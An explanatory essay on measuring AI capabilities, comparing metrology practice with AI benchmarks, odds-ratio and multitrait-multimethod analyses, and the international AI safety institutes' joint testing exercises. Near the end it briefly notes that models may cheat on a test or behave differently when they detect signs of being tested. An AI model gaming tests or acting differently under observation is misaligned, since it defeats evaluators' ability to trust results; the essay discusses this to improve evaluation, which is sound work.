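The benchmark scores and the trial results measure different things. On a benchmark, researchers compare a model's answers with those of experts. In the trial, they compared beginners who had a model with beginners who had the internet, on work that required manual skill. A model could know more than any expert and still add little if beginners could find enough on YouTube, which both groups rated as the most helpful resource.

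However, the trial is weak evidence that AI had no effect. There were only nine successes, and the ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with a model doubling a novice's chances. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is less reliable than the planned one.

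The models often gave novices incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so a lack of manual skill doesn't explain every failure. Either the benchmarks overstated the models' knowledge, or the novices didn't know how to ask. Giving experts the same models and planning problems would help separate these explanations, because the benchmarks would be at fault if the experts got wrong answers too.

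## Can AI evaluators settle their disagreements as metrologists do?

Evaluators can't tell whether a biology benchmark and a laboratory trial contradict each other until they agree on what a capability is. Physicists who disagreed about the proton radius shared a definition of it, but researchers who write about AI measurement have proposed quite different accounts of capability.

### What kind of thing is a capability?

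Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, considers whether a capability might be a quantity like length. In the formal theory he uses, measurement starts with comparisons. If rod A is longer than rod B, and B is longer than rod C, then A is always longer than C, so we can give the rods numbers that preserve their order. To do the same for AI, evaluators would judge which systems are at least as capable as which others and check that these comparisons are equally consistent. Perrier warns that they may not be. If one model is better than another at some tasks and worse at others, a single scale may not exist, and evaluators would need several scales or a partial ranking.

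Perrier also points out that the type of scale determines which arithmetic is valid. On an *ordinal* scale, only the order is meaningful. On an *interval* scale, such as Celsius, differences are also meaningful, and on a *ratio* scale, such as mass, both differences and ratios are. Perrier classes leaderboard rankings as ordinal, so a rise from 40 to 60 percent may not be the same improvement as a rise from 60 to 80. His paper outlines a research programme and does not test whether any real capability meets the conditions.

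*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a capability is a *disposition*, meaning what a system would do under certain conditions. Its standard example is fragility. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if hit hard enough, and we can measure its fragility by finding the force at which it breaks. Similarly, an AI system's ability to do arithmetic is the way its chance of a correct answer changes as problems need more steps, bigger numbers or more carrying. To measure this ability, evaluators have to choose these features before the test, vary them systematically and record how the success rate changes.

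In their view, benchmarks don't do this. They compare benchmarking to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without any theory of heat. Someone dips eight objects into the tea, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, and counts how many react. If five do, the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5 percent. Hotter tea would get a higher number, but the same tea could too if the objects were different, and nobody could extend the scale to tea so hot that all eight react.

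They make a similar objection to *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the same table of right and wrong answers, so a question counts as difficult simply because many systems failed it. Adding or removing other systems can therefore change a system's estimated ability even though the system itself hasn't changed.

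METR's time horizon comes closer to what Voudouris and colleagues want, because it relates success to human completion time, a feature of the tasks that doesn't depend on how AI systems perform. But nobody has shown that a longer human completion time is what makes a task harder for a model. A task may take a person eight hours because it requires difficult reasoning or a lot of typing.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) compare AI capabilities to the concepts that social scientists study, such as democracy or ideology. People disagree about what these concepts mean, so social scientists first define them explicitly and then design an instrument to match the definition, such as a questionnaire or a marking guide. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often skip the definition. Two benchmarks of mathematical reasoning may then measure different things. MATH was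 designed with problem-solving in mind, whereas FrontierMath was designed out of interest in what AI might contribute to research.

If two tests use the same definition and give different results, at least one of them is faulty. If their definitions also differ, the cause is harder to find. Wallach and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several kinds of evidence about a test, including *convergent validity* (it agrees with other sound tests of the same thing) and *discriminant validity* (it doesn't agree too closely with tests of something else). Some mathematics scores seem to lack discriminant validity, because they correlate with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data.

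These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Most people agree on what it means to fix a bug, so the main problem for that kind of skill is finding out how success depends on the task, as Voudouris and colleagues propose. People mostly disagree about how to define concepts such as "reasoning" or "harmful text", so the approach of Wallach and colleagues is more useful there. Perrier's question of whether the systems keep the same order applies in both cases.

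### Five steps for a disputed estimate

Suppose that two organisations publish very different scores for one model. The accounts above, together with the tests that Rayleigh and others used to tell a faulty method from two different quantities, suggest the following procedure:

1. Fix the measurand. Both organisations write down which model version, safeguards, harness, tasks and budget they used, and what they counted as success. If they find that they meant to measure different things, as with METR's three horizons for Sol, they can publish both figures with labels.

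2. Repeat each run without changing anything. The repeats reveal how much the score varies by chance. If the organisations swap setups and repeat each other's runs, they may also find mistakes.

3. Cross models with methods, so that every model goes through every method. With only one model, nobody can tell whether a method raises all scores or favours that model.

4. Inspect the pattern. The organisations check whether the models keep the same order in both methods, and whether the second method helps them all to the same degree.

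5. Predict something new. Each side writes down what its explanation implies for a model or a setting that nobody has tried, and then they run that test.

### An invented example

Suppose models X and Y attempt the same tasks in two harnesses. In harness A, X scores 40 percent and Y scores 20. In harness B, which gives the models better memory, X scores 60 percent and Y scores 36.

In percentage points, harness B helps X more, by 20 points against 16. In relative terms it helps Y more, because Y's score rises by 80 percent and X's by only 50. These comparisons ignore the fact that no score can rise above 100 percent, so a gain becomes harder to make near the top. Statisticians often use the *odds* instead, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

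odds = p/(1 − p)

X's odds rise from 40/60 to 60/40, and Y's rise from 20/80 to 36/64. Both increase by a factor of 2.25, which is called the *odds ratio*. The four scores therefore fit a simple formula:

odds = a × h

where a depends only on the model and h only on the harness. If h is 1 for harness A and 2.25 for harness B, then a is 0.667 for X and 0.25 for Y. This fits the idea that the harnesses measure one quantity with two calibrations, like two thermometers of which one always reads three degrees higher. The formula also makes a prediction. If a third model, Z, scores 30 percent in harness A, it should score about 49 percent in harness B.

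Now suppose that Y had scored 70 percent in harness B instead of 36:

| Model | Harness A | Harness B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 60% | 2.25 |
| Y, first version | 20% | 36% | 2.25 |
| Y, second version | 20% | 70% | 9.3 |

In the second version, X is ahead in harness A and Y is ahead in harness B. No conversion factor can reconcile these results. If scores in both harnesses rose with a single ability, the model with more of that ability would be ahead in both.

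Equal odds ratios don't prove that the harnesses measure one ability, though. Two different abilities would produce the same pattern if they rose together from one model to the next, as height and arm length do in people. Both harnesses might also share an error, such as a marking program that rejects some correct answers. The formula also doesn't identify the feature of harness B that makes the tasks easier, which Voudouris and colleagues would want to know.

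A reversed order doesn't prove that there are two abilities, either. Harness A might have cut off Y's answers, or Y might have cheated in harness B. If harness A cut off Y's answers, removing the limit should raise Y's score there. If Y is instead better at using stored notes, taking the notes away in harness B should lower Y's score much more than X's.

Evaluators would also need a lot of tasks. With 100 tasks, Y's 10-point lead over X in harness B is only 1.5 times its standard error, and 500 tasks would raise that to 3.3. An evaluator who found an odds ratio of 2.25 for both models with 100 tasks also couldn't rule out that the true ratios were 2 and 3.

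### Adding a second ability

A coding test run in harness A may mainly measure how well a model works with harness A, rather than how well it codes. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait–multimethod table* to investigate this kind of problem in psychological testing. A trait is whatever a test is supposed to measure. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and calculate the correlation between every pair of results.

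Suppose that evaluators test 20 models on coding and mathematics in both harnesses and get these (invented) correlations:

| | Coding, harness A | Maths, harness A | Coding, harness B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, harness A | 0.82 | | |
| Coding, harness B | 0.48 | 0.41 | |
| Maths, harness B | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Two tests of the same ability should agree better than two tests of different abilities. Here, coding scores from the two harnesses correlate at only 0.48, while coding and maths scores from harness A correlate at 0.82. The scores depend more on the harness than on the subject, so calling them measures of coding and maths would be misleading. The labels would be much better justified if coding scores correlated at 0.85 across harnesses, and coding and maths scores at about 0.4 within each harness.

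This method needs many models. A correlation of 0.5 measured on 20 models has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. The method is also harder to apply to AI than to people, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything, which makes any two tests correlate. Evaluators could compare only models released at about the same time, but that would leave fewer models.

### What governments found when they tested together

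The closest thing AI evaluators have to a key comparison is a series of joint tests by government institutes. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US set up a network in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The UK is coordinating the network in 2026.

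Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first test. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their results differed by more than 5 percentage points. They shared their code, read the model's answers together, and found that they had extracted the final answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the British 94.8 ± 0.6 and the American 96.4 ± 0.5.

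If those margins are standard errors, the British and American results still differ by about 2 sigma, which is not unusual. The institutes looked for the problem because their results disagreed, so they could easily have missed an error that affected all three equally. They discussed registering future plans in advance, which would also make it harder to adjust a method until it gives the expected answer.

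On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the American score was 82.7, the Singaporean 77.5 and the British 73.3. The American team told the model to reason step by step and tailored detailed instructions to the benchmark, while the others gave it basic instructions. No team had made a mistake, but the American team had measured what the model could do with careful prompting, and the other two had measured what it did with little help. The institutes kept all three scores and reported the spread. They couldn't tell which choice mattered most because the setups differed in several ways, including four worked examples that Singapore gave the model.

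The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for marking the answers. Kenya, for example, marked and analysed the answers in Kiswahili, and Australia also ran independent tests. Every laboratory in a key comparison brings its own apparatus, whereas this exercise relied largely on Singapore's, so it was a weaker check on the method than the pilot.

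The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one part examined how agents handled sensitive information and fraud. Two AI models marked the agents' work, and people checked the marks. The models' marks differed from the people's in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, mostly because the models were too lenient. Adan and colleagues note that the automatic marking was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and that the network has no Indian member who could have checked the first two.

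In the other part, the British, Australian and EU institutes tested two models on hacking puzzles. The institutes agreed on common settings and then changed them one at a time, including the prompts, the tools and the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference to the success rate, and most other changes had little effect. Raising the temperature significantly reduced the success of only one model. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), identifies it as Model E, but UK AISI's summary calls it Model F. The detailed results support the full report, so the summary probably swapped the names.

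This exercise also tested each model with each method, and some of its results resemble the invented example. On Intercode, a benchmark of 79 puzzles, one prompt change lowered Model E's success rate from 67.5 to 62.8 percent and Model F's from 56.5 to 50.8 percent. This multiplied the odds of success by almost the same factor, 0.81 for E and 0.79 for F. Another prompt lowered E's rate by 5.5 percentage points and F's by only 0.9. The institutes' overall analysis found no significant effect from changing the prompt, so both patterns may be due to chance.

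The models also ran into bugs in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. These tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have made the models look less capable than they were.

The US did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise published by the network. Singapore and South Korea have since run a smaller follow-up on whether agents leak information during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up accounts for new employees (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

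### Open questions and the metrology institutes

The network's members have agreed on some principles. UK AISI's list of them includes deciding what a test is for before designing it, publishing enough detail for others to repeat it, and estimating the uncertainty in its results. Members and companies did not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, or on how to test complete AI systems rather than models.

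None of these principles covers what to do when two sound evaluations disagree. Keller and colleagues, at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), list how to compare or combine the results of different evaluations among their open questions, and note that practitioners need valid methods for resolving conflicting benchmark results. They also ask how well tests of general problem-solving predict performance on particular jobs, which is the kind of question a linking theory would answer.

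CAISI is part of NIST, the US national metrology institute, but metrology institutes elsewhere have mostly worked on narrower uses of AI. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), lists European projects on software that analyses heart traces, mammograms, data from wearable devices and pollen samples. Such software is easier to assess than a general-purpose model because it has a specific job and experts can often check its answers. NPL suggests that metrology institutes could provide reference data and methods for estimating uncertainty. It thinks they would be unwise to compete with large technology companies, and that the continuing certification of AI systems is probably outside their remit.

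### Where the comparison with physics fails

National metrology institutes don't profit from a particular value of the kilogram. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that make and sell AI systems also design and promote many of the evaluations. They object to the habit of presenting these evaluations as if they were technical standards, which experts usually agree on through a recognised body. Adan and colleagues note that developers also decide which outside evaluators get access to their models, and that researchers who rely on this access may feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings.

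A company's own figures can still be right. OpenAI's scores for its models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, were close to an outside tester's, but we know this only because the tester could run the same models.

Another difference is that protons are the same everywhere and don't change, whereas developers update AI models and withdraw old ones. Perrier notes that measurement normally assumes the property stays fairly stable while someone measures it. NIST could repeat BIPM's measurement of Newton's constant years later, but nobody outside a company can repeat a test on a model the company has withdrawn. Models with published weights, such as the one in the network's pilot, avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy. For other models, evaluators can at least keep complete records of the runs and rescore them under different rules.

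Unlike the length of a steel rod, an AI system's behaviour may also change in response to signs that it is being tested. The report on the third joint exercise recommends realistic tasks and tools partly for this reason. Repeating a test doesn't solve the problem, and different organisations could get matching but misleading results because all their tests look artificial. Voudouris and colleagues propose varying the signs of supervision as they would any other feature of a test, and recording how the system's behaviour changes. This would help, but only with the signs that evaluators think of.

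The most basic difference is that AI evaluators have no shared theory linking their measurements. Physicists need such a theory to compare the proton radius measured in ordinary hydrogen with the radius measured in muonic hydrogen. No established theory predicts a model's score on one coding benchmark from its score on another, or its value to a company from either score. A large gap between two such scores is therefore not evidence that one of them is wrong.

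Regnault also lacked a sound theory of heat when he rejected mercury thermometers for disagreeing with each other. Voudouris and colleagues cite early thermometry as a precedent for progress without a mature theory. AI evaluators could apply Regnault's comparability test now. They could run one model through several versions of a test that differ only in ways that should not matter, such as task order or file names, and reject the test if the scores differ by more than chance allows. The comparison of GSM8K scores was in effect a check of this kind, and the three institutes found the cause of their disagreement within about two months.

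Regnault had the advantage of thermometers that gave steady readings, whereas an AI model's results vary from run to run. He was also lucky that gases expand in nearly the same way. Nobody knows whether AI capabilities have a comparable regularity. If models' rankings keep changing from one kind of test to another, evaluators may have to report scores for several abilities instead of the single number people now want.
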